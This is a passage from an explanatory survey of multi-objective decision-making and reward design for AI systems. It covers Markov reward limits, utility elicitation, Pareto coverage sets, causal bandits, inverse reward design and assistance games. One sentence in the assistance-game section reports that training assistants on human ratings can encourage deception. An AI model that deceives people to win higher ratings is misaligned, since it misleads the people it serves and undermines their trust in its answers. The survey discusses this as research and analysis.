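Bowling and colleagues use a similar case to show that goals with such limits can violate both independence and continuity. The hospital could still reasonably keep its limit instead of setting a price for each complication. A limit on the complication rate is an ordinary policy, and the hospital may consider it a better statement of its goal than any price.

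### Goals that no Markov reward can express

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes tasks that no Markov reward can express. One is to always move in the same direction on a grid. An agent can do this by always going north, always south, always east or always west, but no Markov reward makes these four policies better than all the others.

A smaller task shows why. An agent alternates between two rooms and can take action 1 or action 2 in each. It should take action 2 in exactly one room, but either room will do. If both acceptable policies are optimal, switching actions in either room must not change the total, so taking action 2 in both rooms or in neither is also optimal.

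*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) shows that two rewards with limits solve the problem. Suppose each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. The discounted count of action 2 is then 0 if the agent never takes it, 10 if it always does, and about 5.3 or 4.7 if it takes it in only one room. Requiring a count between 2 and 8 picks out exactly the acceptable policies. No single threshold can do this, because the acceptable counts lie between two unacceptable ones.

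Miura gives general conditions for separating good policies from bad ones, describing each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. One reward with one threshold can separate them if and only if no mixture of good policies has the same frequencies as a mixture of bad ones. Several rewards, each with its own threshold, can do so if and only if no single bad policy has the same frequencies as a mixture of good ones. For policies that never randomize, this second condition holds whenever no good policy has the same frequencies as a bad one. These results cover only sorting policies into acceptable and unacceptable, and don't show how to choose the best.

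Abel and colleagues also tested random tasks in small environments, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, Markov rewards could express some of the tasks but not all. The share they could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Real tasks are not random, so these results don't show how often designers would face a task that Markov rewards can't express.

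In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) consider rules that rank every policy by its average total reward on each of several objectives. They prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce such a ranking only if a weighted sum of the original rewards also does. Except in trivial cases, a single Markov reward therefore can't reproduce rankings that are based on absolute priorities among objectives, the lowest average total, the number of targets met, or the total on one objective subject to a limit on another.

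They also prove a limit on how Markov rewards can express caution about risk. Someone may prefer a certain reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or 0, although the gamble averages 5.5. Taking the square root of the total expresses this caution, since it gives about 2.2 for the certain reward and an average of about 1.7 for the gamble. But replacing one Markov reward with another can't add caution if both rank every conceivable sequence of steps the same way and each step counts at least half as much as the one before. The two rewards' totals are then the same quantity on different scales, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit, so both rewards rank gambles the same way.

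This is consistent with Silver and colleagues' statement that a scalar reward can represent risk aversion, provided that rewards can depend on past events. Their definition allows the environment to use the whole history when it produces a reward, so each reward could equal the increase in the square root of the running total. The agent may need to know that total to learn the best behavior.

Another kind of goal depends on what an agent *could* do. An agent told to "always be able to return to the start" must keep a way back, but it doesn't have to use it. In a known environment, a designer can list the states with no way back and penalize them. But Skalse and Abate prove that no ordinary reward function expresses such a goal in every environment. They think this matters because designers often use reinforcement learning when they don't know the environment.

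These negative results depend on what counts as expressing a task. If the designer only wants one particular policy to be optimal, and that policy doesn't randomize or depend on the past, a suitable Markov reward always exists. Skalse and Abate also require the reward to rank imperfect policies correctly, because agents in complex environments rarely find the best one. That requirement is reasonable, but a reward that ranks a few policies wrongly may still be good enough. They leave open how much a designer could lose by using the closest Markov reward.

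### Existence, knowledge and other people

Whether a single number exists is a mathematical question once someone has specified the preferences and the kind of reward. People still dispute whether good preferences must satisfy the axioms. For example, completeness requires a judgment on every pair of options, but some philosophers consider values such as justice and mercy incomparable. Bowling and colleagues prove what a person has to give up by rejecting an axiom, but they don't claim that every goal satisfies the axioms.

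Even when a single number can represent conflicting objectives, people may be unable to state it in advance. The kidney patient has four possible outcomes and needs only two break-even judgments, because the best and worst outcomes are fixed at 1 and 0. Ten yes-or-no attributes give 1,024 outcomes and require 1,022 judgments, unless the person assumes some simpler structure. People also choose inconsistently. Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal is different from the behavior of someone pursuing it, but a designer who wants to learn the goal often has little evidence besides people's choices.

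The designer may also need to know which environment the agent will work in. Abel and colleagues show that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. Designers who are unsure of the right weights can represent that uncertainty explicitly, as a later section explains.

Choosing on behalf of many people raises a further problem, even if each person has a clear utility function. Skalse and Abate summarize a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Suppose every individual has a utility function, the group has one too, and the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is. Then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities.

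Suppose the two patients care only about their own expected years of healthy life. Harsanyi's conditions then rule out choosing (4, 4), because no weighted sum selects it. Both patients would prefer the coin toss, which gives each of them 5 years on average. A clinic that chooses (4, 4) to avoid leaving one patient with nothing overrides what both patients want before the toss. The clinic could argue that it has to answer to the patient who loses, but it would have to reject one of Harsanyi's conditions.

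The theorem also does not determine the weights. A person's utility function has no natural unit, so multiplying all of one patient's utilities by 3 changes none of that patient's choices but triples their influence on the sum. Likewise, even if defendants, judges and possible victims each had consistent preferences about COMPAS's mistakes, the court would still need some other basis for deciding how much each person's preferences count.

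## How can a decision with several objectives be modelled and solved?

There are several standard ways to model a decision with competing objectives, and each requires something different from the decision-makers. Some require exact trade-offs before anyone has seen the options, while others leave the trade-offs until a program has worked out what is possible.

The kidney-stone hospital is a useful test case if its program can choose the operation by stone size. The table uses the clearance rates from the records and the invented complication rates of 30% for open surgery and 15% for keyhole surgery. It assumes that complications don't depend on stone size.

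| Policy | Small stones | Large stones | Stone cleared (%) | No complications (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All open | open | open | 83.3 | 70.0 |
| Open for small | open | keyhole | 81.2 | 77.4 |
| Open for large | keyhole | open | 80.0 | 77.7 |
| All keyhole | keyhole | keyhole | 77.9 | 85.0 |

All four policies are Pareto-optimal, so the hospital needs something more to choose between them.

### Asking for a utility function

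A patient whose outcomes have ten yes-or-no attributes would need to make 1,022 break-even judgments to state a complete utility function. The standard work on multi-attribute utility, Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, shows how to manage with far fewer. The main requirement is that a person's attitude to gambles on some attributes stays the same whatever the levels of the others. If this holds for every group of attributes, the utility function u satisfies

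1 + K·u = (1 + K·k₁u₁)(1 + K·k₂u₂) … (1 + K·kₙuₙ)

Here uᵢ runs from 0 for the worst level of attribute i to 1 for the best. The number kᵢ is the utility of an outcome with attribute i at its best and all the others at their worst, and K is set so that the best outcome has a utility of 1. Ten yes-or-no attributes therefore require only ten judgments, one for each kᵢ. If the kᵢ add up to 1, the formula becomes a weighted sum.

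The kidney patient gave a cleared stone with complications a utility of 0.7. Suppose the same patient gives a remaining stone without complications 0.4. These utilities add up to 1.1 rather than 1, so a weighted sum doesn't quite fit. A coin toss between the best and worst outcomes has an expected utility of 0.5, and one between the two middle outcomes has 0.55. Both gambles offer a 50% chance of a cleared stone and a 50% chance of complications, so a weighted sum would give them the same score, but this patient prefers the second.

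If complications are equally likely whether or not the stone clears, all keyhole gives this patient an expected utility of 0.819 and open for small gives 0.816. If the patient had answered 0.75 instead of 0.7, open for small would have the higher expected utility. A utility function can rank any option added later, but close decisions depend on precise answers to questions about imaginary gambles.

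### Limits and priorities

The hospital could clear as many stones as possible within its earlier limit of complications in at most 20% of patients, instead of stating trade-offs. Without drawing lots, it can meet this limit only by giving everyone keyhole surgery. If it draws lots, it can clear more stones by giving open surgery to about 65% of patients with small stones and keyhole surgery to everyone else. This clears 80.0% of stones, with complications in exactly 20% of patients.

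A limit also implies a trade-off between objectives. Raising this limit by one percentage point would clear about 0.4 percentage points more stones, so a hospital that insists on 20% is rejecting that trade-off. The owners should examine such trade-offs before setting a limit, and they should decide what to do if no policy meets it.

A strict priority ordering requires only a ranking of the objectives. If clearing stones comes first, the hospital must choose all open, because complications could only break a tie. In 2015, Wray and colleagues softened this with a method, described by Hayes and colleagues, that allows some slack, meaning a loss on the first objective that the owners will accept for a gain on the second. With 3 points of slack, the hospital would choose open for small. With 5 points, it would choose open for large, which gives up another 1.2 points of clearance to avoid 0.3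 points of complications. Few hospitals would want that exchange, but the rule accepts any loss within the slack for any gain on the second objective.

Turning a priority ordering into a reward can also break the ordering. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a small language model to write research proposals, which a second model checks against five primary criteria, such as feasibility, and four secondary ones, such as length. The paper describes the reward as lexicographic, but its published formula does not always put primary criteria first. A proposal that meets at least four primary criteria earns one point for each of those only, while any other proposal earns one point for every criterion it meets, primary or secondary. A proposal that meets three primary and all four secondary criteria therefore earns 7, while one that meets all nine earns 5. Giving five points for each primary criterion and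 one for each secondary criterion would have kept the intended order.

### Drawing the decision

An influence diagram is a causal graph with two extra kinds of node, rectangles for decisions and diamonds for objectives. An arrow from a variable to a decision means that the decision-maker knows the variable's value when choosing. In the hospital's diagram, stone size and operation both have arrows to clearance, operation has an arrow to complications, and clearance and complications each have an arrow to their own diamond. An arrow from stone size to operation means that the surgeon sees the stone's size on a scan before choosing the operation. Without this arrow, the surgeon would have to choose the same operation, open or keyhole, for every patient.

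A program solves the diagram by working backwards from the last decision. For each set of facts the decision-maker might have at that point, it calculates the average result of each option on each objective. The usual method then weights the objectives, adds them up and keeps the option with the best total. If the owners haven't agreed on weights, the program can instead keep a list of results for each option and discard those that are not Pareto-optimal. It would keep (93.1, 70) and (86.7, 85) for small stones, and (73.0, 70) and (68.8, 85) for large stones. Combining these gives the four policies in the table.

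The owners have to state what they will know at each decision and what influences each objective. Drawing the diagram makes these assumptions easier to challenge. For example, a surgeon might notice the missing arrow from stone size to complications and say that large stones cause more of them.

### Keeping the rewards separate

Influence diagrams become unwieldy when a decision repeats many times. The operator of a dam decides every day how much water to release, and each release affects the water level on later days. Hayes and colleagues represent such problems as a multi-objective Markov decision process, which has six parts:

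- the possible states, such as water levels
- the available actions, such as gate settings
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and action
- the probabilities of the starting states
- a discount γ for later rewards
- a reward vector for each step

For the dam, the objectives could be power production, irrigation and flood prevention. The value of a policy π is also a vector:

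V(π) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

where rₜ is the reward vector at step t. The owners have to name the objectives and agree how to measure them, but they don't have to choose weights before the program starts learning.

Hayes and colleagues argue that the common alternative, adjusting a single reward until the behavior looks acceptable, leaves engineers to guess at trade-offs that a government should make. The effects of a weight are also hard to predict, since doubling the weight on power doesn't necessarily double power production. As evidence, they compare two studies of a controller for a wet clutch, which should engage quickly but smoothly. The first combined both aims in one reward and got acceptable results, but the second tried several ways of combining them and found some better policies.

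Separate rewards also make mistakes easier to diagnose. If a robot breaks a vase, a program with a single reward can report only that swerving would have scored 3.451 points less. With separate rewards, it can report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of hitting the dog by 0.5%. The owner can then judge whether the program overestimated that risk or gave it too much weight.

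Owners can still forget an objective. In another of the guide's examples, a city trains a traffic controller with total pollution as one objective, then sees on a map that pollution is high around a school. The city has to add pollution near schools as a separate objective and train again.

### A policy for every weighting

If the owners will eventually use a weighted sum but don't yet know the weights, a program can prepare a convex coverage set. For every possible weighting, this set contains at least one policy with the highest weighted sum. One method for finding it is Optimistic Linear Support, which repeatedly uses an ordinary solver for problems with one objective. Let w be the weight on clearing stones and 1 − w the weight on avoiding complications. Each policy's score is then a straight line in w. For all open it is 83.3w + 70(1 − w). The method works as follows:

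1. Run the solver at w = 0 and w = 1. It finds all keyhole and all open.
2. Find the weight at which these two policies score the same. This is about 0.74, where both score 79.8.
3. Run the solver at that weight. It finds open for small, which scores 80.2, so this policy joins the set.
4. Find where the new policy's line crosses its neighbors' lines. It crosses all keyhole at about 0.70 and all open at about 0.78.
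5. Run the solver at both weights. Neither run finds a higher score, so the set is complete.

If several crossing points remain untested, the method starts with the one where the score could still improve most. It can safely stop when no crossing point gives a better policy. Because each policy's score is a straight line, a policy that beat the set somewhere between two tested weights would also beat it at one of those weights, and the solver would have found it there.

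The hospital should use "all keyhole" if w is below 0.70, "open for small" if w is between 0.70 and 0.78, and "all open" if w is above 0.78. "Open for large" is not the best policy at any weighting. Comparing the four policies by hand would have been quicker, but 20 kinds of patient would give over a million policies, and the solver doesn't need to list them.

Other methods handle all weightings at once. For each state and action, Convex Hull Value Iteration, for example, stores every vector of future rewards that would be best under some weighting. More recent work uses neural networks. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) uses one network that takes the preferences as input. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution* (2026) finds that a single policy trained on a weighted sum covers the Pareto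 front poorly, and that switching between several basic policies covers it much better.

### When the owners need the whole Pareto front

A convex coverage set is enough if the owners' preferences are a weighted sum of the objectives, whatever the weights turn out to be. This applies to a company that trades several commodities at changing market prices, because the prices are the weights.

The set is also enough for any other rule that prefers more of each objective, as long as the rule applies to average results and the owners allow randomizing. Some random mix of the policies in the set then matches or beats any policy outside it. For example, the open-for-large policy clears 80.0% of stones, with complications in 22.4% of patients. If the hospital instead chose at random, using the open-for-small policy 64% of the time and the all-keyhole policy the rest, it could clear the same share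 with complications in only 19.9%.

The owners need the whole Pareto front if they don't use a weighted sum and can't randomize. Suppose the hospital accepts complications in at most 22.5% of patients and insists that patients with the same size of stone get the same operation. Open for small has a complication rate of 22.65%, just over the limit, so the best choice is open for large, which isn't optimal under any weighting.

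Instead of drawing lots, a hospital can alternate between treatments, for example by giving open surgery to two of every three patients with small stones. This policy is not random, but each decision depends on earlier ones. Hayes and colleagues point out that such policies can beat every non-random policy that depends only on the current state, so a complete Pareto front has to include them.

None of this covers owners who apply a nonlinear utility function to each individual result and then average the utilities. A patient who will have only one operation might judge results this way. When Hayes and colleagues wrote their guide in 2021, nobody had defined a coverage set for such owners.

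If the objectives are the interests of different people, a preference for fairness can narrow the front. One test is to sort each option's results from lowest to highest and calculate their running totals. In the home-nursing example, (10, 0) becomes (0, 10), (4, 4) becomes (4, 8) and (5, 5) becomes (5, 10). An option fails if another option's totals are all at least as high and at least one is higher. If (5, 5) is possible, both of the others fail. If it isn't, (10, 0) and (4, 4) both remain, and the clinic still has to choose between them.

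### Trading profit against welfare with noisy scores

Even with agreed weights, a program can only estimate how much an action would contribute to each objective. Rolf, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data*, study a policymaker who selects individual cases, such as loans or videos. Selecting a case brings a profit p and a change in welfare v, and either can be negative. With a weight α on welfare, the best policy selects a case if

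(1 − α)p + αv ≥ 0

Varying α from 0 to 1 traces the Pareto front. Weighted sums are enough to find the whole front here because both objectives are averages over many cases and the policies may randomize. Each further gain in welfare requires giving up more profit than the last.

In practice the policymaker has only predicted scores. Rolf and colleagues consider all policies that depend only on these two scores, and concentrate on the simplest, which puts the predictions into the formula in place of p and v. The resulting loss in the weighted objective is at most

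(1 − α) · (average error in profit) + α · (average error in welfare)

where errors count as positive whichever way they go. A wrong decision happens only when the true and predicted combined scores have different signs. The loss is then the distance of the true score from zero, which can't be larger than the error. With α = 0.5 and average errors of 0.2 for profit and 0.6 for welfare, the policymaker loses at most 0.4 per case.

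The simple policy is the best of its class if both scores are calibrated among cases with the same pair of predictions. This condition can fail badly when welfare is harder to predict than profit, as it often is. Suppose true welfare has a standard deviation of 1, the error in its score has a standard deviation of 2, and both are normally distributed around zero. Given only a welfare score of 3, the best estimate of true welfare is 0.6, but the simple policy uses 3. Simulations combined this much noise in the welfare score with a more accurate profit score and a correlation of 0.5 between true welfare and true profit. Putting more weight on the welfare score eventually reduced welfare, because the profit score predicted welfare better.

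The first real dataset describes abalone, a shellfish. Profit depended on meat weight and shell area, and welfare on age, since harvesting older animals is more sustainable. Rolf and colleagues trained models to predict profit and welfare from measurements such as weight and diameter. With only 33 training examples, the policies still offered a useful range of trade-offs. With 16, the welfare predictions were so poor that taking them into account at all lowered welfare.

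The second dataset covers 39,817 YouTube videos. The profit score was based on the number of views, and the quality score on a model's estimate of the chance that a video promotes a debunked conspiracy theory. Compared with the policy with the most engagement, a policy with 0.1% less engagement had 1.1% higher average quality. At α = 0.8, where quality was already high, raising it by a further 0.3% reduced engagement by 5.2%.

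These results suggest that a company that considers only engagement could improve quality while losing very little engagement. But the curve is based on predicted quality, and the 541 hand-labeled videos used to check it were also used to train the quality model. View counts also reflect what YouTube chose to promote, so they don't show how many views it would lose by promoting something else.

Rolf and colleagues also show that some fairness rules are trade-offs of this kind. Suppose a lender maximizes profit but must approve similar shares of two groups. It then chooses the same policy as if it had assigned positive welfare scores to members of the disadvantaged group and negative scores to members of the other group. Narrowing the permitted gap between the groups has the same effect as raising α.

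### Choosing interventions on a causal graph

In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among actions and can discover their average rewards only by trying them. In a causal bandit, each action is an intervention on some of the variables in a causal graph. Doing nothing, written do(), is also an action. *Multi-Objective Causal Bandits* (Elahi, Ghasemi and Kocaoglu, 2026) extends causal bandits to problems with several rewards.

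In the main example, two hidden fair coins, U₁ and U₂, each show 0 or 1. If nobody intervenes, X is 0 when both coins show 1, and otherwise X is 1. The first reward, Y₁, is 1 if X and U₁ are both 1. The second, Y₂, is 1 if X is 0.

| Action | Average Y₁ | Average Y₂ |
|---|---|---|
| do(X = 0) | 0 | 1 |
| do(X = 1) | 0.5 | 0 |
| do() | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Doing nothing gives 0.25 for Y₂ because both coins show 1 a quarter of the time. It gives 0.25 for Y₁ because that reward needs U₁ to be 1 and U₂ to be 0.

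Neither of the other actions beats doing nothing, since each has a lower average on one reward. But suppose the learner picks do(X = 0) with probability λ and do(X = 1) otherwise. The averages are then

0.5(1 − λ) for Y₁ and λ for Y₂

Both are above 0.25 whenever λ is between 1/4 and 1/2. For example, both are 1/3 when λ = 1/3. An algorithm that compares actions only in pairs would keep trying do() forever.

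Elahi and colleagues' algorithm keeps a range of plausible values for each action's average on each reward. It discards an action if some mixture of other actions has a low end above that action's high end on every reward. In 50 runs of 25,000 rounds, it discarded do() every time, after about 12,900 rounds on average. A version that compared actions in pairs never discarded it, and its total regret was almost twice as high.

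Mixtures also matter when one objective has a limit. Suppose the learner wants as much Y₂ as possible while keeping the average of Y₁ at 0.25 or more. Doing nothing meets the limit and gives 0.25 for Y₂, but a fair coin toss between the two interventions also meets it and gives 0.5. A second algorithm learns such mixtures. Its total violations are guaranteed to grow more slowly than the number of rounds, so it may break the limit often while learning. That may be acceptable for a budget, but not for a safety limit that must hold every time.

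The causal graph can rule out interventions before learning starts. With 15 variables that can each be 0 or 1, there are up to 3¹⁵, or about 14 million, interventions, because the learner can set each variable to either value or leave it alone. If no reward shares a hidden cause with any variable that influences it, and no reward directly influences another, the learner only needs to consider interventions that set all the direct causes of the rewards. Any other intervention produces some mixture of values of those direct causes, and the learner can produce the same mixture by setting them to each combination of values in the same proportions.

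Hidden causes complicate this. Suppose a hidden coin determines X, and the reward is 1 when X matches the coin. Left alone, X always matches, but if the learner sets X, it matches only half the time. The algorithm therefore has four steps:

1. Mark every variable that shares a hidden cause with a reward it influences.
2. Remove the marked variables from the graph, but keep the influences that run through them.
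3. Repeat until there are no more variables to mark. The remaining direct causes of the rewards are one set worth trying.
4. Start again with some of the marked variables set from outside, to find the other sets.

Elahi and colleagues prove that this finds exactly the sets of variables that could be Pareto-optimal in some model that fits the graph. Their result corrects Theorem 4.8 in a 2025 paper on multi-objective causal Bayesian optimization by Bhatija and colleagues. According to that theorem, a set could be Pareto-optimal if and only if it passed a test on the graph, but some sets that pass the test cannot be Pareto-optimal.

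In one counterexample, doing nothing passes the old test even though it is never necessary. One variable in that graph, X₃, affects only the second reward and shares no hidden cause with it. Without an intervention, the second reward is an average over the natural values of X₃. Setting X₃ to its best value does at least as well and doesn't change the first reward. In two larger examples, five sets of variables pass the old test and only two pass the new one. Trying the extra sets wastes trials, and in simulations the shorter lists consistently led to lower regret.

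All of this assumes the graph is correct. If an analyst overlooked the hidden coin in the matching example, the method would discard the option of leaving X alone, which always succeeds, and keep only interventions that succeed half the time.

### Configuring language-model agents

Two systems from 2026 apply multi-objective methods to programs built around language models. *MOAE* (Jiang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) improves an agent's performance on one request at a time without retraining the model. The agent makes a first attempt, and an evaluator scores the attempt on task performance, the quality of its steps and safety risk. Another model then rewrites the agent's instructions in three ways, each meant to improve one of the scores, and the agent tries again with each version. A second round brings the total to seven attempts.

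The system keeps all the Pareto-optimal attempts during the search and chooses between them only at the end. It first excludes attempts that did worse than the original on the task or on safety, then compares the rest in order of priority, starting with the quality of the steps. The table shows results for one of three models tested on 180 travel-planning requests.

| Method | Task score | Safety risk |
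|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 0.748 | 0.304 |
| Seven independent attempts | 0.816 | 0.280 |
| Search with an equal-weight sum | 0.792 | 0.207 |
| MOAE, usual choice | 0.844 | 0.208 |
| MOAE, best task score | 0.871 | 0.247 |
| MOAE, lowest risk | 0.650 | 0.063 |

The last three rows come from the same searches, so an owner who changes priorities doesn't need to search again. The usual choice also had a higher task score than the equal-weight search on the other two models, though its risk was slightly higher on one of them. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that other weights might have done better and that several confidence intervals overlap in their analysis of the search. The search used about seven times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as a single attempt.

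*MoMHa* (Mukherjee and Tanjim, 2026) uses a weighted sum instead. An AI coding agent repeatedly rewrites the code around a language model, such as the code that builds its prompts and checks its answers. The system ranks each version by accuracy plus safety minus a penalty for tokens, where 1,000 tokens cancel out one percentage point of accuracy. A similar search for accuracy alone reached a safety score of 0.569, compared with 0.781 for the weighted sum.

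The weighted sum also did better than a two-stage search, which first improved accuracy within safety requirements and then reduced tokens while holding accuracy roughly steady. Its average accuracy was 0.611, against 0.584 for the two-stage search, and it used 95 fewer tokens per example. Mukherjee and Tanjim attribute this to the first stage fixing the structure of the code, so that the second can't, for example, replace two separate checks with a single one that runs only when the model is unsure.

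The coding agent also received the separate scores for accuracy, safety and tokens. When it received only the combined score, accuracy fell to 0.604 and safety to 0.754. This suggests that separate measurements can be useful even when a single score determines which version is selected. But each area had only 50 test examples, so differences this small may be due to chance.

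## How can uncertainty about the objective itself be represented?

A hospital that has a policy for every weighting of its objectives still has to choose one policy. Its owners may not know which weighting they want, or they may disagree about it. A designer can represent this uncertainty in the program instead of guessing a weighting. The program can keep every weighting that fits people's answers so far, give each possible objective a probability, or look for a policy that performs acceptably under many objectives.

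### Narrowing the weights with questions

Suppose a clinic has three options, which score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (6, 6) on two objectives. The owners agree to combine the scores in a weighted sum but know only that the weight w on the first objective is between 0.3 and 0.7.

| Option | Score at w = 0.3 | Score at w = 0.7 | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| (0, 10) | 7 | 3 | 4 |
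| (6, 6) | 6 | 6 | 1 |

Minimax regret, the rule used earlier for unknown effects, also works for unknown weights. Here it selects (6, 6), which scores at most 1 point below the clinic's best option, whichever weights are correct.

*RIGA* (2023) sets out the general method. Let W be the set of weights that remain possible. The worst loss from choosing x instead of y is

R(x, y) = max over w in W of [u(y; w) − u(x; w)]

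The worst regret of x is the largest R(x, y) over all available y. While the recommended option's worst regret is above a tolerance the owners have chosen, the program asks a question, removes the weights that conflict with the answer and recalculates.

The clinic's program could ask whether the owners prefer (10, 0) or (6, 6). If they prefer (10, 0), then 10w is at least 6, so w is at least 0.6. (10, 0) is then best at every remaining weight, and the program can stop. If they prefer (6, 6), then w is at most 0.6, and the program must also ask them to compare (6, 6) with (0, 10). At most two questions are needed to settle the choice, although they never reveal the exact weight.

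Finding good questions is harder. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) describes questions about the midpoint of a range, which halve the range whatever the answer. For the clinic, the question would be whether w is above 0.5, but the smallest worst regret would still be 1 after either answer. Because halving the range may not reduce the regret, the paper's method looks for the question that could most reduce the regret between the recommended option and its strongest rival.

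*UCP-Networks* (2013) considers choosing the question whose least helpful answer reduces regret the most. In the clinic example, this rule gives no reason to prefer any question about w, because each has a possible answer that leaves the regret at 1. Two questions would settle the choice, but the rule looks only one question ahead. The paper acknowledges that planning for the least helpful answer may be inappropriate, and mentions probability distributions over the weights as an alternative. If all weights from 0.3 to 0.7 were equally likely, asking for a comparison of (10, 0) with (6, 6) would have a 25% chance of settling the choice at once.

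The offline method in *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020), which fixes its questions in advance, halved the worst-case regret on average in tests on randomly generated data. These tests don't show how well it copes with real people, who make mistakes. An owner might carelessly say they prefer (10, 0) to (6, 6) and also (0, 10) to (6, 6). The first answer requires a weight of at least 0.6 and the second a weight of at most 0.4, so no weight fits both. *Learning Modulo Theories for preference elicitation in hybrid domains* (2015) describes regret-based methods as unsuitable for realistic use because they assume perfect answers.

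Low regret also doesn't mean the program has learned the weights. Suppose the owners have shown that w is at least 0.6, and then a fourth option, (8, 4), becomes available. It scores 6.4 at a weight of 0.6 and 6.8 at 0.7, while (10, 0) scores 6 and 7, so the program has to ask again. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) aims to learn the weights themselves because accurate weights remain useful when the available policies change.

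The two aims coincide if the options are varied enough. Treat the weights as a vector of length 1, and suppose the options include every such vector with no negative entries. If the true weights are w, the best option is w itself, and choosing v instead costs

1 − v · w = |v − w|² / 2

Reducing the worst regret to ε²/2 therefore puts the weights within a distance of ε. For an ε of 0.1, the regret has to fall to 0.005.

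### Treating a stated reward as evidence

A program can also treat the reward that a designer wrote as evidence of what the designer really wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) assumes that designers tend to choose a proxy reward that leads to good behavior in the environment they have in mind while writing it. If w is the true reward and w̃ the proxy, the chance of choosing that proxy is

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β · V(w̃, w))

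Here V(w̃, w) is the average true reward that a robot would earn in the training environment by following the proxy. The number β says how reliably the designer picks good proxies, and at zero the choice is random. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w̃ | w) · P(w)

Suppose a designer is programming a delivery robot for a park and can either penalize driving on grass or ignore it. The penalty would make the robot keep to the paths instead of cutting across the lawn. Keeping to the paths is 2 points better than cutting across if the lawn matters, but 1 point worse if it doesn't, because the paths take longer. The designer chooses the penalty, and β is 1.

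1. If the lawn matters, the chance of this choice is e² / (e² + 1), or 0.88.
2. If the lawn doesn't matter, the chance is e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + 1), or 0.27.
3. If both possibilities started out equally likely, the probability that the lawn matters is now 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27), or 0.77.

The method is most useful for things the designer never thought about. If the training park has no flower beds, how well a proxy does there doesn't depend on what flower beds are worth. So a proxy that ignores them is no evidence that they don't matter, and the robot keeps its prior. Suppose the prior gives a 50% chance that driving through a flower bed loses 10 points, and otherwise nothing. A shortcut through one that gains 2 points then has an expected value of 2 − 5 = −3, so the robot goes around, whereas a robot that took the proxy literally would drive through.

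The designer can supply the missing information by writing a second reward for a park with flower beds. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) combines several such proxies, each written for its own environment, by multiplying their probabilities. This assumes that the designer writes each one independently, given the true reward. If the designer copies a mistake from one park to the next, the program counts each copy as new evidence.

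That method maximizes expected reward, which is the same as planning with the average of the possible reward functions. The average can hide a serious risk. If an unfamiliar surface is equally likely to be worth +5 or −5, its average is zero and the robot treats it as harmless. A robot using maximin would avoid the surface, but it would also avoid many others that are fine.

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains that the update also depends on knowing which proxies the designer could have chosen and how the robot would behave under each. The park example has only two proxies and two routes, but with a realistic number of proxies, the program has to approximate the calculation.

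### When is it worth asking?

In inverse reward design the person writes a reward and then leaves. An assistance game keeps the person involved. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, define it as a game in which a human and an assistant act in the same environment and share one reward function. The reward depends on parameters θ, such as the plan of a house, that only the human knows at first. Both players try to maximize

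E[Σ γᵗ⁻¹ · R(sₜ, human actionₜ, assistant actionₜ; θ)]

where sₜ is the state at step t. The assistant can't see θ, but it can learn about θ by watching what the human does.

Laidlaw and colleagues contrast assistance games with training an assistant on people's ratings of its answers. People can give high ratings to unhelpful answers, so such training can encourage deception. Fooling the human doesn't raise the assistant's reward in an assistance game, because the reward depends on the human's actual goal.

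The assistant also has a reason to ask questions. An answer is worth

(average score of the best choice after the answer) − (score of the best choice now)

Suppose an assistant at the clinic thinks the weight on the first objective is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7. The options (10, 0) and (0, 10) each have an expected score of 5, while (6, 6) scores 6 with either weight, so (6, 6) is the best choice now. If the assistant asked for the weight and got a truthful answer, it could choose an option that scores 7, so asking is worthwhile if it lowers the score by less than 1 point.

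If the person answers wrongly 20% of the time, following the answer gives an expected score of 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 3 = 6.2, so the question is worth only 0.2. If the error rate is 25% or higher, the assistant should choose (6, 6) whatever the person says, so the question is worth nothing. A careless answer only shifts the probabilities, whereas in the regret method it could eliminate every possible weight.

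### An assistant that has not seen the plan

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft. A human wants to build a particular house on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, and the assistant must help without seeing the plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work. Correctly placing or breaking a block earns 1 point, and doing so incorrectly loses 1.

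PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning method, placed mostly wrong blocks at the start of training, so it learned to stop placing them and do almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing an action. A neural network predicts the rewards and the human's next actions, and AssistanceZero uses these predictions to plan by searching through possible sequences of moves.

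The table shows average results over 1,000 rounds with a simulated human and houses that were not used in training.

| | House completed | Human's place and break actions | House built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

With AssistanceZero, the simulated human completed more of the house with 21% fewer actions. The assistant could start with work that required little knowledge of the plan, such as digging out the foundation. It also learned from corrections. Once, it built the walls too high, and when the human broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

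The simulated human in this test was the same one the assistant had trained with, so the results with real players are stronger evidence. The assistant significantly reduced the number of actions these players needed, and they rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. But every goal was a house from the same kind of collection, and the reward always counted correct blocks. The experiment shows that an assistant can handle an enormous number of goals if the kind of goal is known in advance.

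### Policies that are acceptable in many futures

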